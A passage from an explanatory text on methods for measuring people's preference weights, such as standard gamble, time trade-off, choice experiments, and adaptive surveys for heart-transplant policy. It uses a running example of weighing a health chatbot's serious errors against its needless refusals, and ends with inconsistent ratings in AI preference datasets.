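The standard gamble gave higher values than the time trade-off for all three conditions, as it had in earlier research. After the corrections, the differences were no longer statistically significant. Loss aversion accounted for a large part of the correction in both methods. Correcting for it alone lowered the value of the mildest condition from 0.665 to 0.537 in the time trade-off and from 0.750 to 0.630 in the standard gamble.

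The two methods differ mostly in how bad the conditions are relative to death. On average, the mildest condition is 0.335 of the way from full health to death in the time trade-off, but 0.25 of the way in the standard gamble. This makes death 3 times as bad as the condition by the first method and 4 times as bad by the second. The methods give similar results when the conditions are compared with each other. The most severe condition is 1.8 times as bad as the mildest in the time trade-off and 1.9 times as bad in the standard gamble.

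Ana's weight of 20 is the less reliable kind of ratio, because a serious error is the bottom end of her scale, as death is in the health questions. The students' median loss aversion was 2, meaning that losses counted double. The same correction for loss aversion would reduce Ana's weight from 20 to 10.5 and Ben's from 4 to 2.5. A developer might get more stable ratios by measuring both refusals and errors against a third outcome worse than either, although the corrections also reduced the ratios between the health conditions the students judged, from 1.8 and 1.9 to about 1.4.

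The corrected values may still be wrong, even though they agree. When the researchers replaced each student's measured responses with standard mathematical curves, gaps of about 0.1 remained. The corrections also assume that people treat the certain outcome as their starting point, which nobody has tested for the time trade-off. Of the 97 students, 29 rated some condition below another that was no better in any respect. The correction also moved the students' average for the mildest condition further from the official Dutch value of 0.876.

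### The UK's new health values

Health services use these methods on a large scale to calculate quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs, which multiply years of life by the value of people's health during those years. Many countries describe that health with a questionnaire called the EQ-5D-5L. It covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain, and anxiety or depression, each with five levels of severity, so it can describe 5⁵ = 3,125 health states. A value set gives each state a number.

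*A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L* (Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues, 2026) used the composite time trade-off in 1,200 interviews, 92 per cent of them by video. Each participant valued 10 states. The interviews covered 102 states, and the researchers used a statistical model to estimate the values of the others. They excluded answers that participants marked as ones they would reconsider. In the resulting value set, the worst state has a value of −0.567, close to the −0.594 in the UK's 1990s values for an older version of the questionnaire. Anxiety or depression and usual activities now count for more than they did then.

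NICE, which assesses treatments for the health service in England, argued for the change partly because the old answers dated from the early 1990s and were unlikely to reflect current views. It has required the new values in its standard analyses for adults since 27 August 2026. NICE reports that the new values raised the cost per additional QALY by an average of 59 per cent for medicines that do not change how long people live. The medicines' prices were the same, so the increase came from lower estimates of their benefits.

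Similar methods can still lead to different weights. An earlier value set for England combined the composite time trade-off with a discrete choice experiment, which infers values from choices between described states. A government-commissioned review criticised some of its interviews and its handling of inconsistent answers, though these criticisms remain disputed. *EQ-5D population norms for England* (Cheng, Li and Thakumar, 2026) applied both value sets to the same 7,169 people's answers about their own health. The averages were almost identical, at 0.891 with the UK values and 0.885 with the England values. Among people who rated their health as very bad, the averages were 0.243 and 0.313. A developer can therefore have two sets of weights that score ordinary answers similarly but rare, serious failures differently.

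### The person trade-off

A person trade-off asks how many people would have to receive one benefit for it to be as good as giving a different benefit to a fixed number of others. For example, a health service might be able to cure either 100 people of condition A or N people of condition B. The interviewer raises and lowers N, as with years or probabilities, until the respondent finds the two programmes equally good. If that happens when N is 400, curing one person of B is worth 100 / 400 = 0.25 times as much as curing one person of A.

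For the health assistant, one programme could spare a single user a serious error while the other spares N users one needless refusal each. If Ana is indifferent at N = 20 and Ben at N = 4, their weights are the same as before. But Ana may think it unfair for one user to suffer serious harm so that many others can avoid a small annoyance, and so answer 60 instead of 20. That answer combines how bad she finds an error with how she thinks harm should be shared among users. If the developer later adds a rule that protects the worst-off users, her concern for fairness will count twice.

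Cooper and colleagues measured a similar effect without using person trade-offs. Participants first chose for themselves between a certain life and a gamble on a better or worse one. They then chose as policymakers between giving everyone the same life and giving some people a better life and others a worse one. In choices that did not involve death, the median participant accepted a 1 in 5 chance of the worse life for themselves, but not a 1 in 2 chance. As a policymaker, the median participant let 1 in 10 people have the worse life, but not 1 in 5.

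When the answers are converted to the kind of weight used for Ana and Ben, the personal choices make falling from the best life to the worst about 3 times as bad as falling from the best to the middle one. The policy choices make it about 7 times as bad. Of the participants, 73 per cent were more averse to inequality in society than to risk in their own lives. Some of the difference may be due to order, because the personal choices always came first. Still, a developer should not assume that people want for all users what they would choose for themselves.

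The person trade-off also assumes that benefits to different people can be added together. A respondent who believes that no number of refusals could outweigh one serious error has no indifference point.

### Swing weighting

Swing weighting compares improvements that have a stated size. The respondent imagines an assistant that is at its worst on every feature, then picks the feature they would most like to move from worst to best. That move, or swing, gets 100 points, and the respondent rates the other swings relative to it.

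In the first example, one swing removes 1 serious error per 1,000 answers and the other removes 10 needless refusals. The developer turns points into weights by dividing each swing's points by the size of the swing.

| | Points for 1 fewer error | Points for 10 fewer refusals | Points per error | Points per refusal | Weight on an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 100 | 50 | 100 | 5 | 20 |
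| Ben | 40 | 100 | 40 | 10 | 4 |

The points are ratings, so the interviewer still has to check that they correspond to indifference. Ana's 50 points imply that she would find 20 fewer refusals exactly as good as 1 fewer error. If she disagrees when the interviewer asks her to compare the two, she should change the rating.

Swing weighting doesn't require questions about gambles, deaths or payments, and a respondent can rate several features in a few minutes. Its main weakness is that people may rate how important a feature sounds and ignore the size of the swing. If the second swing removed 20 refusals instead of 10, Ana should give it 100 points. If she still gave it 50, each refusal would be worth 2.5 points, and her weight on an error would come out as 40. The interviewer can detect this mistake by asking again with a different range. Asking "How important is accuracy compared with helpfulness?"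 is worse, because it gives no range.

Like the first example, the method also assumes that the values of the features are additive.

### Willingness to pay

Willingness to pay is the most a person would pay to get one outcome instead of another. An interviewer can ask for the amount directly or offer different prices to find the point where the person stops accepting. If Ana would pay at most 2 dollars to avoid a serious error and 10 cents to avoid a needless refusal, her weight on the error relative to the refusal is 2 / 0.10 = 20. If Ben would pay at most 40 cents and 10 cents, his weight is 4.

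Whitfill and Slocum used this format to collect preference strengths for more than 25,000 pairs of chatbot responses. Their five labellers saw a prompt and two responses and stated what they would pay to replace the worse response with the better one, out of a fixed budget for all the prompts. The labellers reported that each judgement took roughly 6 to 10 per cent longer than picking the better response, so the method takes far less time than an interview.

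The amounts distinguish large improvements from small ones. In one pair with a high amount, 6.34, the worse response to a question about data structures was only a spreadsheet error message. In a pair with a low amount, 0.13, both responses explained the term "nuclear family" accurately, and the better one was more formal and informative. These two examples come from a large dataset and don't show how precise the amounts are.

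Willingness to pay depends on income. A rich person may offer ten times as much as a poor person for both improvements. This does not change the ratio between one person's two amounts, but it affects comparisons between people if a developer uses money as a common scale. Even the ratio is reliable only if each dollar is worth the same to that person however much they have already spent. Whitfill and Slocum assume this, which is reasonable for small sums but not for sums that would change how someone lives.

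Their labellers also paid nothing. People often state higher amounts when they know they won't have to pay, a problem called hypothetical bias. Whitfill and Slocum acknowledge that collecting the money would be better, and cite two meta-analyses of the bias. If Ana doubles both of her amounts, her weight is still 20. But if she doubles only the amount for the serious error, perhaps because a high figure sounds responsible, her weight rises to 40. A fixed budget forces labellers to make trade-offs between prompts, but they still aren't spending their own money. A developer could give labellers a bonus and deduct what they offer for a better answer to one of their own questions, but this would not work for errors that harm other users.

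The procedure also affects the answers. Attema, Krol and colleagues (2017), in *New findings from the time trade-off for income approach*, used three procedures to estimate what people would pay for a year in good health. The answers were highly skewed and looked plausible only after the researchers removed the highest and lowest 5 per cent. Even then, the three procedures gave considerably different results.

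### Choosing a question format

| Method | What it assumes | Cost | What it suits | Use with AI outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard gamble | People take stated chances at face value and judge gambles by their average value | Several choices per outcome, and more for rare outcomes | Decisions that involve risk | Whether to answer or decline a single question |
| Time trade-off | Each unit of time counts equally, and a condition is equally bad however long it lasts | About a minute per condition, with a trained interviewer | Lasting conditions | Versions of an assistant that people use for weeks, but not single answers |
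| Person trade-off | Benefits to different people add up | Several choices, and some people refuse to trade | Policies that affect many people | Rules for all users, if views on fairness should count |
| Swing weighting | Features have separate values, and ratings reflect the size of each swing | A few ratings per person, plus checks | A short list of measurable features | Versions that differ in error rate, refusal rate or speed |
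| Willingness to pay | Each dollar is worth the same to a person, and people would pay what they state | 6 to 10 per cent more time than picking a winner | Many small improvements | Pairs of responses, in large numbers |

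## Asking for comparisons and estimating weights from them

Someone who can't say how many needless refusals are as bad as one serious error can usually still choose between two assistants that differ in how often they make each mistake. A researcher can estimate the weight from many such choices at different exchange rates between refusals and errors.

### Building options from features

In a discrete choice experiment, researchers describe every option by the same short list of features (attributes), each with a few possible values (levels). People then choose between options with different levels. ISPOR's *Discrete Choice Experiments*, an explainer from a professional society for health economics, lists the method's assumptions: people value an option for its attributes, choose the option they value most, and will accept a worse level of one attribute to get a better level of another.

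*Examining national health insurance fund members' preferences and trade-offs* used questions of this kind to survey health insurance members in Kenya. In one sample question, clinic A was 1 kilometre away, with a one-hour wait, clean rooms and "harsh and abusive" staff. Clinic B was 5 kilometres away, with a three-hour wait, rooms that were not always clean and respectful staff. Neither clinic always had drugs in stock. Anyone who picks clinic B values respectful staff more than the shorter trip, shorter wait and cleaner rooms combined.

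For the health assistant, a developer could use three attributes with three levels each, such as serious errors (1, 2 or 3 per 1,000 answers), needless refusals (10, 30 or 50 per 1,000) and waiting time (2, 7 or 12 seconds). These give 27 possible assistants and 351 possible pairs, too many for one person to judge. *Patient willingness to pay and preference for cervical cancer treatments* used five attributes with three levels each, which gave 243 possible treatments, and reduced these to ten questions with three treatments in each.

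The attributes have to vary independently across the selected pairs. If the assistant with fewer errors were also the faster one in every pair, nobody could tell whether people were choosing it for its accuracy or its speed. The pairs also need to offer different exchange rates between the attributes, because each choice only gives an upper or lower bound on the weight.

A small selection of comparisons usually lets researchers estimate the value of each attribute separately, but not whether the value of one depends on the level of another. If Ana cares less about refusals when an assistant makes many errors, a small survey can produce a wrong weight without any sign of it in the data.

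According to ISPOR, each person typically answers 8 to 16 questions. *Stated Choice Methods in Long-Acting and Extended-Release HIV Technologies*, a review of 50 studies, found a median of five attributes and 12 questions (range 6 to 24). Researchers who need more answers often divide the questions into blocks and give each person one block, as did 12 of the 18 studies in *Patient, Physician, and Caregiver Preferences for Lung Cancer Treatment*. Blocks work well for estimating a group's weights but leave few answers for estimating any one person's.

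### From choices to weights

The usual analysis is a logit model, which is the Bradley–Terry formula with a weighted sum of features as the score:

score = (coefficient on errors × number of errors) + (coefficient on refusals × number of refusals)

Suppose Ana answers two kinds of question many times. When she can have either 1 fewer error or 15 fewer refusals, she picks the error 73 per cent of the time. When the alternative is 25 fewer refusals, she picks the error only 27 per cent of the time. The logit formula turns these percentages into score gaps of about 1 and −1. If avoiding an error adds e to the score and avoiding a refusal adds r, then

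e − 15r = 1

e − 25r = −1

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 10r = 2, so r = 0.2 and e = 4. Errors and refusals both lower the score, so a statistics program would report coefficients of −4.0 per error and −0.2 per refusal. Ana's weight on an error is therefore

−4.0 / −0.2 = 20

Real surveys contain many different pairs, and most people see each pair once. A computer fits the coefficients to all the choices at once, as it does for a reward model. When a question has three or more options, the probability of choosing one is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the options' scores. *Statistical Methods for the Analysis of Discrete Choice Experiments* describes this version, the conditional logit, as one of the most common approaches.

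Researchers often pool everyone's answers because 12 choices provide little information about one person. Pooling Ana's choices with Ben's would produce a weight between 4 and 20 that matches neither person's. A mixed logit model avoids this by estimating the distribution of the coefficients across the population, although the researcher has to assume the form of that distribution.

### Why researchers report ratios

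A coefficient is hard to interpret on its own because it depends on the unit. If the developer counted refusals in tens, Ana's coefficient on refusals would be −2.0 instead of −0.2, with no change in what she wants. *Preferences for prenatal diagnosis of sickle‐cell disorder* dealt with this problem by dividing one coefficient by another when it compared how much patients and health workers valued a test's accuracy, timing and risk of miscarriage. Economists call this ratio the marginal rate of substitution, and it is an exchange rate like Ana's 20.

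Coefficients also shrink when people choose less consistently. If Ana were tired, her coefficients might be −2.0 and −0.1. She would then pick 1 fewer error over 15 fewer refusals 62 per cent of the time instead of 73, but the ratio of her coefficients would still be 20. For this reason, *The physical environment matters*, which studied how people shopped for T-shirts and bananas in different rooms, interpreted only the relative sizes of its coefficients. It divided them by the coefficient on price to get willingness to pay.

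Many studies also report each attribute's relative importance, which is easy to mistake for its weight. Relative importance is usually the difference in score between an attribute's best and worst levels. In the survey above, errors range from 1 to 3, a score difference of 2 × 4.0 = 8, and refusals range from 10 to 50, a score difference of 40 × 0.2 = 8. The two attributes would be equally important by this measure, although Ana counts one error as much as 20 refusals. If refusals had ranged from 10 to 90, they would have been twice as important as errors.

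However, ratios become unstable when the coefficient in the denominator might be close to zero. If the standard error of Ana's −0.2 is 0.1, the data are compatible with anything from about −0.004 to −0.396, and her weight could be anywhere from 10 to 1,000. *A new baseline model for estimating willingness to pay* (Carson and Czajkowski, 2019) shows that the standard error of such a ratio is undefined, even though common methods produce a reasonable-looking number. In the paper's simulated example, the standard deviation of the ratio was 0.82 after 100 random draws and more than 12,000 after 100 million.

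They fix this by writing the lower coefficient as an exponential, which keeps it from reaching zero or changing sign. The standard error is then finite, but the weight can still be very large. More data also helps. Carson and Czajkowski cite a rule that the usual formula is adequate if the lower coefficient is more than 8.75 times its standard error. At that threshold, the uncertainty in Ana's refusal coefficient would put her weight between about 16 and 26.

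### Best–worst scaling

In best–worst scaling, a person picks the best and the worst of three or more items. Asking for two choices gets more information from each question. With four items, the answers settle five of the six pairwise comparisons, leaving only the order of the middle two unknown. *Experimental measurement of preferences in health and healthcare using best-worst scaling* (Mühlbacher, Kaczynski and colleagues, 2016) reports 53 uses of the method in health research and describes three versions of it.

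| Version | What people see | Example for the health assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Object case | A list of items without levels | Which of wrong doses, needless refusals, slow answers and long answers is most important to fix, and which least? |
| Profile case | One option, with a level for every attribute | An assistant makes 2 errors and 10 refusals per 1,000 answers and takes 12 seconds. Which of these is its best feature, and which its worst? |
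| Multiprofile case | Three or more complete options | Which of these three assistants is best, and which is worst? |

The object case can handle long lists. *Can language enhance physical therapists' willingness to follow Choosing Wisely recommendations* tested 60 recommendations in 15 blocks of seven questions, with four recommendations per question. Each therapist answered one block and, for each question, picked the recommendations they were most and least willing to follow.

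The simplest analysis subtracts the number of times people picked an item as worst from the number of times they picked it as best. Mühlbacher and colleagues warn that these scores give an order of importance but not a rate of substitution. A developer could learn that people care more about wrong doses than about refusals, but not how many refusals are as bad as one wrong dose. The object case is therefore more useful for deciding which features to include in a choice experiment than for replacing the experiment. The multiprofile case does give rates of substitution, because people choose between complete options.

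### Comparing patients in a kidney exchange

*Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) used people's comparisons to guide an algorithm's decisions. In a kidney exchange, patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors, and an algorithm chooses the swaps. The researchers first asked 100 people online which facts about patients should count. The most common answers were age (which the instructions had mentioned as an example), health-related behaviour and general health.

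The researchers then described eight imaginary patients. Each was 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before their diagnosis, and had either skin cancer in remission or no other major health problem. Another 289 people compared all 28 pairs. They chose the 30-year-old who rarely drank and had no other major health problem in 94.0 per cent of that patient's comparisons, and the 70-year-old who drank heavily and had skin cancer in remission in 6.4 per cent.

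Fitting a Bradley–Terry model gave the most popular patient a score of 1 and the runner-up, a young light drinker with cancer in remission, a score of 0.24. In Freedman and colleagues' form of the model, the chance of choosing the first patient over the second is 1 / (1 + 0.24), or 81 per cent. They point out that the scores do not mean saving the first patient is four times as important, since they reflect how reliably people chose one patient over the other.

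They also fitted a model with one coefficient per attribute. The scores in the printed table appear to be matched to the wrong patients, because the scores fit the model's formula only in a different order. In that order, being 70 multiplies a patient's score by 0.09, heavy drinking by 0.13 and cancer by 0.29. The coefficients are the logarithms of these multipliers, so age counted about 2.0 times as much as cancer, and drinking 1.6 times as much. The three coefficients nearly reproduce the eight separately estimated scores, so treating the attributes as additive lost little accuracy here.

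Freedman and colleagues used the scores only to break ties between sets of swaps that would help the same number of patients. Nobody had compared saving two patients of one kind with saving three of another, so the answers could not justify giving up a transplant. In simulations of five years of matching, the standard and adapted algorithms both matched about 62 per cent of patient–donor pairs, but the adapted one matched the highest-scoring patients nearly twice as often as the lowest-scoring. The change mostly affected pairs whose blood types made them hard to match.

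The researchers then replaced the scores with almost equal numbers in the same order, from 1 down to 0.993, and the results barely changed. A ranking was enough because the algorithm used it only to break ties. An algorithm that could accept fewer transplants in order to favor certain patients would need actual weights.

### Choosing each question from earlier answers

Once Ana has turned down one more error in return for ten fewer refusals, there is little point in asking whether she would accept it for five fewer. A fixed survey may include that question anyway, but in an adaptive survey each question depends on the earlier answers. The bisection searches used for standard gambles are adaptive in this way, but they estimate only a single number. With several features, the questions have to narrow down the possible combinations of weights.

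Suppose Ana and Ben both find an extra 5 seconds of waiting as bad as 6 refusals. In units of one refusal, Ana's weights on 1 error, 10 refusals and 5 seconds are 20, 10 and 6, and Ben's are 4, 10 and 6. Only the ratios matter, so we can divide each person's weights by their total. Ana's become 0.56, 0.28 and 0.17, and Ben's become 0.20, 0.50 and 0.30. The first two weights determine the third, so each person is a point in a triangle. A and B mark Ana and Ben:

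```
weight on 10 refusals

1.0 |\
    |  \
    |    \
    |      \
    |        \
0.5 |    B     x
    |        /   \
    |      /    A  \
    |    /           \
    |  /               \
0.0 |/___________________\
    0.0       0.5       1.0

            weight on 1 error
```

The survey asks whether 1 fewer error is better than 10 fewer refusals. The line from the bottom left corner to x marks the weights that make the two equally good. Ana chooses 1 fewer error, so her weights must be below the line, and the survey discards everything above it. Ben chooses 10 fewer refusals, so for him the survey discards everything below it.

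The most useful next question cuts the remaining area in half. For Ana, the survey could ask whether 1 fewer error is better than 10 fewer refusals and 5 fewer seconds together. The dividing line is vertical, at 0.5. She picks the error again, since 20 is more than 10 + 6, and a quarter of the triangle remains.

A "too close to call" answer rules out more possible weights than a choice does, because it leaves only a narrow strip around the line where the two options are equally good, rather than everything on one side of it. Suppose Ana says that 1 fewer error and 20 fewer refusals are too close to call, and that she would notice a difference worth more than 2 refusals. An error must then matter between 18 and 22 times as much to her as a refusal, whereas a choice would have given only a minimum or a maximum. This assumes that the answer means the options are nearly equal. People may also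 give it because they are tired or cannot compare the options, and their true weights may then be ruled out.

An ordinary mistake can do the same damage, because later questions cover only the weights that remain. Adaptive surveys can allow for this by keeping weights that contradict an answer only slightly, but each answer then rules out fewer weights.

### What people want from heart-transplant rules

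*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) uses an adaptive survey to study how the United States should allocate donor hearts. The country is considering a points system for hearts like the one it already uses for lungs. To set the points, officials ask people which of two patient attributes, such as blood type and distance, is more important, all else being equal. These questions have the same fault as asking whether accuracy matters more than helpfulness, because they give no range for either attribute.

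Zilberstein and colleagues have a different objection, which also applies to the kidney study. Asking which patient should come first mixes up what people want with how to get it. Someone might favour the sickest patients in order to prevent deaths, but a simulation can test whether that rule prevents deaths better than a survey can. They therefore asked respondents to compare the results of whole allocation systems, then used a computer to search for rules that would produce the results respondents wanted.

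Each question described two systems by six outcomes. In one example, option B gained 10.4 years of life per donor heart, compared with 9.7 for option A, and had 692 fewer deaths a year on the waiting list. But it gave transplants to only 57.2 per cent of patients from disadvantaged communities, compared with 62.6 per cent under option A. People could choose A, B or "too close to call". The hypothetical systems did not have to be achievable, so the same weights can still apply if the supply of hearts or medical practice changes.

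#### The two-phase method

The first phase makes cuts like those in the triangle, but with six weights. After each answer, the computer finds a central point among the weights that are still possible. It then builds two options that would be equally good for someone with the weights at that point, but that differ in the direction where the weights are most uncertain. This quickly rules out many possible weights but can stall, because the remaining region may be small but long and thin, which leaves some exchange rates almost unknown. The first phase therefore stops after at most 30 questions.

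The second phase estimates a person's weights by searching for their favourite option. The researchers scale every option so that the squares of its six scores add up to 1. Among these options, a person's favourite always has scores in the same proportions as their weights. For example, if there were only two features, with weights in the ratio 3 to 4, the favourite would score 0.6 on the first and 0.8 on the second.

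The computer starts with millions of candidate options that closely cover the possible weights, and removes those the first phase ruled out. It takes a small random sample of the rest and asks the person to rank the sample by comparing two options at a time. It then removes every option that could not beat the current favourite under any weights consistent with the answers, and repeats this until few enough remain for it to find the best one.

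If the answers contain no mistakes, the final weights are within a distance of 0.05 of the true ones when both are scaled to length 1. Zilberstein and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the expected number of questions, which grows a little faster than the square of the number of features. Both results require utility to be a weighted sum. If we know only that people like more of each good outcome, the number of questions needed to find the best outcome for just two people can grow exponentially with the number of features.

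In simulations with six features, the two-phase method needed fewer questions than either phase alone. A rival method needed about the same number, but the two-phase method had 30 per cent less error when answers were noisy. But its error could still approach 0.35 at the highest noise level, far above the target of 0.05.

#### The respondents and their weights

The researchers shared the survey with academic communities. The 26 people who finished it, 14 of whom had a doctorate, answered an average of 39.8 questions (range 17 to 74). This is about three times as many as in a typical choice experiment, but it produced separate weights for each person. The researchers excluded another 22 people who gave up after an average of 8.3 questions. The results may therefore not hold for patients, the general public, or people who found the questions too difficult or objectionable to continue.

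| Outcome | Range | Mean weight | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained per donor heart | 5–22 years | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| One-year survival among waiting patients who get no transplant | 50–100% | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Patients who get a transplant within a year | 40–100% | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Transplant rate for patients from disadvantaged communities | 20–80% | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Transplant rate for patients who are biologically hard to match | 20–80% | 0.10 | 0.16 |
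| Distance a heart travels (less is better) | 0–1,000 miles | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Each weight applies to a move across the whole range, as in swing weighting, so one extra year of life per heart is worth 0.37 / 17 = 0.022, and one extra percentage point of waiting-list survival is worth 0.28 / 50 = 0.0056. On average, the respondents valued one year of life per heart about as much as 4 percentage points of survival. Averaging hides some large disagreements. The weight on patients who are hard to match has a standard deviation larger than its mean, so a few people must have given that outcome far more weight than most did. Averaging also assumes that weights scaled to the same total are comparable between people.

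#### How well the weights predicted new answers

Each person then answered ten more questions, chosen at random, and their own weights predicted 75.8 per cent of the answers. An answer of "too close to call" counted as correctly predicted only if the weights made the two options exactly equal, which almost never happens. Without the 12 "too close to call" answers, accuracy was 80.0 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

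Accuracy rises to 91.2 per cent if a prediction also counts as correct when the option the person rejected scores at most 0.1 higher than the one they chose. This test is generous, because in the example above the mean weights put option B ahead by only about 0.08. The prediction would therefore count as correct whichever option the person chose, even though the options differ by 692 deaths a year.

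The wrong predictions could come from careless answers or from preferences that a weighted sum cannot express, such as a minimum acceptable survival rate. To look for such preferences, the researchers gave language models the previous answers and explanations of the 13 people who had explained at least one choice. The models correctly predicted between 64.6 and 73.1 per cent of these people's new answers. When the models also received the fitted weights, the best model reached 79.2 per cent, compared with 82.3 per cent for the weights alone.

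The language models therefore did not improve on the weighted sum, but the test was small. The gap between 82.3 and 79.2 per cent is only four of the 130 answers. Two of the three language models, GPT-5.4 mini and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, were also small, so a stronger model might make better use of the explanations.

#### From weights to an allocation policy

Zilberstein and colleagues used the mean weights to train a policy on transplant records from January to March 2019, and tested it in a simulation of April to December. They compared it with the current rules, a greedy policy that gives each heart to the patient predicted to gain the most years of life, and the best allocation a computer could find when given the patient and heart arrivals in advance.

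| | Current rules | Greedy policy | Optimised policy | Perfect foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained per heart | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 | 10.06 |
| One-year waiting-list survival | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% | 87.6% |
| Transplant within a year | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% | 50.3% |
| Transplant rate, disadvantaged communities | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% | 67.3% |
| Transplant rate, hard to match | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% | 60.0% |
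| Miles per heart | 610 | 745 | 731 | 322 |
| Utility under the mean weights | 0.308 | 0.430 | 0.441 | 0.466 |
| Utility relative to perfect foresight | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

The optimised policy improved every outcome except distance, and reached 0.95 of the utility possible with perfect foresight, compared with 0.66 for the current rules. These ratios depend on an arbitrary zero point, so adding 0.5 to every utility would raise the figure for the current rules from 0.66 to 0.84. Measuring how much of the gap between the current rules and perfect foresight each policy closes avoids this problem. The optimised policy closes 84 per cent of the gap, and the greedy policy closes 77 per cent.

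The greedy policy does nearly as well because about nine tenths of the optimised policy's gain over the current rules comes from years of life. Those years are predictions from a statistical model of survival. The elicited weights made the most visible difference for patients from disadvantaged communities, whose transplant rate was 5.4 percentage points higher than under the greedy policy.

#### Comparing outcomes or comparing cases

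The heart study's weights could guide a whole policy, not just break ties like the kidney study's scores, because the study asked people about the quantities that the policy had to trade off. But people may also care how a system reaches its results. Someone might object to ranking patients by how much they drink even if this saved more years of life, and none of the six outcomes could capture that objection. Freedman and colleagues did ask in their first survey which facts about patients should not count.

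To use outcome comparisons, a chatbot developer could show people the error rates, refusal rates and waiting times of two versions and ask which they prefer. This would take minutes, whereas comparing the versions by using them might take weeks. The developer would first have to measure these figures, and anything missing from the list, such as a patronising tone, would get no weight.

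## Checking that the answers are stable preferences

A computer can fit weights to any set of answers, even random ones. If Ana clicked through a survey without reading it, the developer would still get a figure for how many refusals she considers as bad as one error. To find out whether that figure reflects a preference, the developer has to ask for the same judgement again, changing only things that should not matter, and check whether her answer stays the same.

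### Answers without a preference behind them

Opinion pollsters ran into this problem long before AI developers did. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 1964 study in which the political scientist Philip Converse compared people's answers to the same questions at different times. On several issues, the earlier answers barely predicted the later ones. Many people seem to have had no opinion and answered anyway, to be helpful or to avoid looking ignorant. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

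In other cases people care about something relevant but have never settled the particular question. They construct a preference on the spot from whatever comes to mind, which can depend on the wording or order of the questions. People choose differently when told that a treatment has a 90 per cent survival rate than when told that it has a 10 per cent mortality rate, although the two mean the same. Ana might likewise put a higher weight on "answers that could injure someone" than on "factual errors in medical answers", even if the developer meant the same errors by both phrases.

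A constructed preference can still be useful. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who picks A over B in 75 per cent of contexts has a weak preference for A, and that a developer can reasonably train on it. A non-attitude provides no preference to train on, and if people's choices depend on which response came first, the reward model may learn to reward position. Ghafouri and colleagues also accept that people often have stable preferences between a clearly good response and a clearly bad one. The paper mainly concerns judgements about harm, political neutrality and other matters of value.

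### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, asked 173 students to choose between pairs of bets such as this one:

| | Chance of winning | Prize | Loss otherwise | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 99% | $4 | $1 | $3.95 |
| Riskier bet | 33% | $16 | $2 | $3.94 |

About an hour later, the students imagined owning a ticket for each bet and named the lowest price they would sell it for. They had chosen the safer bet about half the time, and in 83 per cent of those cases they now asked a higher price for the riskier one. When they had chosen the riskier bet, they priced the safer one higher only 6 per cent of the time.

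Careless mistakes should have gone in both directions about equally. The students were not indifferent between the bets either. On a scale from 1 to 4, they rated the strength of their preference for the safer bet at 3.10 on average when they later reversed it, and at 3.06 when they did not. In another experiment, 14 students played the bets for real money and could revise their answers after hearing their earlier ones. The two reversal rates were still 56 and 11 per cent.

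Lichtenstein and Slovic explain the reversals by how people arrive at each answer. Someone naming a price starts from the prize, because both are in dollars, and adjusts downwards too little. Someone choosing between two bets has no such starting point. An experiment with 49 pairs of bets supports this. The size of the prizes affected only the prices people named, and the size of the losses affected only their choices.

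This inconsistency is worse for a preference weight than ordinary noise. Ignoring the small losses, the safer bet's chance of winning is 66 percentage points higher, and the riskier bet's prize is 12 dollars larger. A student who chooses the safer bet values each percentage point at more than 18 cents of prize money (12 / 66). If the same student puts a higher price on the riskier bet, each point is worth less than 18 cents. No single weight fits both answers, and asking more questions of either kind would make each estimate more precise without reconciling them.

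The gap between the standard gamble and the time trade-off is a milder case of the same problem. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) also found it in judgments of chatbot responses, where both human and AI annotators sometimes score one response higher and then pick the other in a direct comparison. The paper suggests the two responses in such pairs may be close in quality, so these contradictions may matter less than the students'.

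When two methods give different weights for the same person, a developer can check whether the difference changes which version that person prefers. If Ana's weight on an error is 20 by one method and 14 by the other, she prefers version P either way, because both are above 10. If the second method gives 6, her answers do not show which version she wants. The developer could then prioritize the method that most resembles the real decision, or show Ana the conflict and ask her to resolve it.

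### Contradictory ratings in two AI datasets

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for contradictions in two existing datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbot responses in conversations. For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) collected 15,000 ratings from 100 annotators, who rated from 0 to 100 how harmful it would be to answer each of 150 prompts. They chose many of the prompts because people were likely to disagree about them.

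A program picked pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated, and the researchers counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs were inconsistent (20 per cent), as were 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36 per cent). The PRISM figure is hard to interpret because only 65 of the 136 pairs had both identical prompts and identical responses. In the others, annotators may have thought one response was better.

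The cleanest evidence is the 44 PRISM cases in which the prompt, the response and the model were all the same. The researchers sorted these into four types:

| Type | Example | Scores from one person | Share of cases | Recommended treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The chatbot returns a greeting | 10, 50 and 100 | 57% | Exclude or count for less |
| Constructed preference | The chatbot stays neutral on whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87 and 54 | 32% | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
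| Measurement artifact | The chatbot only repeats the user's message | 47 and 1 | 9% | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | The chatbot agrees that no one who leads an insurrection can be a good person | 63 and 85 | 2% | Use for training |

These shares depend heavily on the researchers' judgement. They classed a contradiction as a non-attitude when they could not think of any preference someone might have about the content, so it is unsurprising that they put all 18 cases with greetings and similar exchanges in that category. They examined only contradictions, so the shares do not measure how common non-attitudes are among all ratings.

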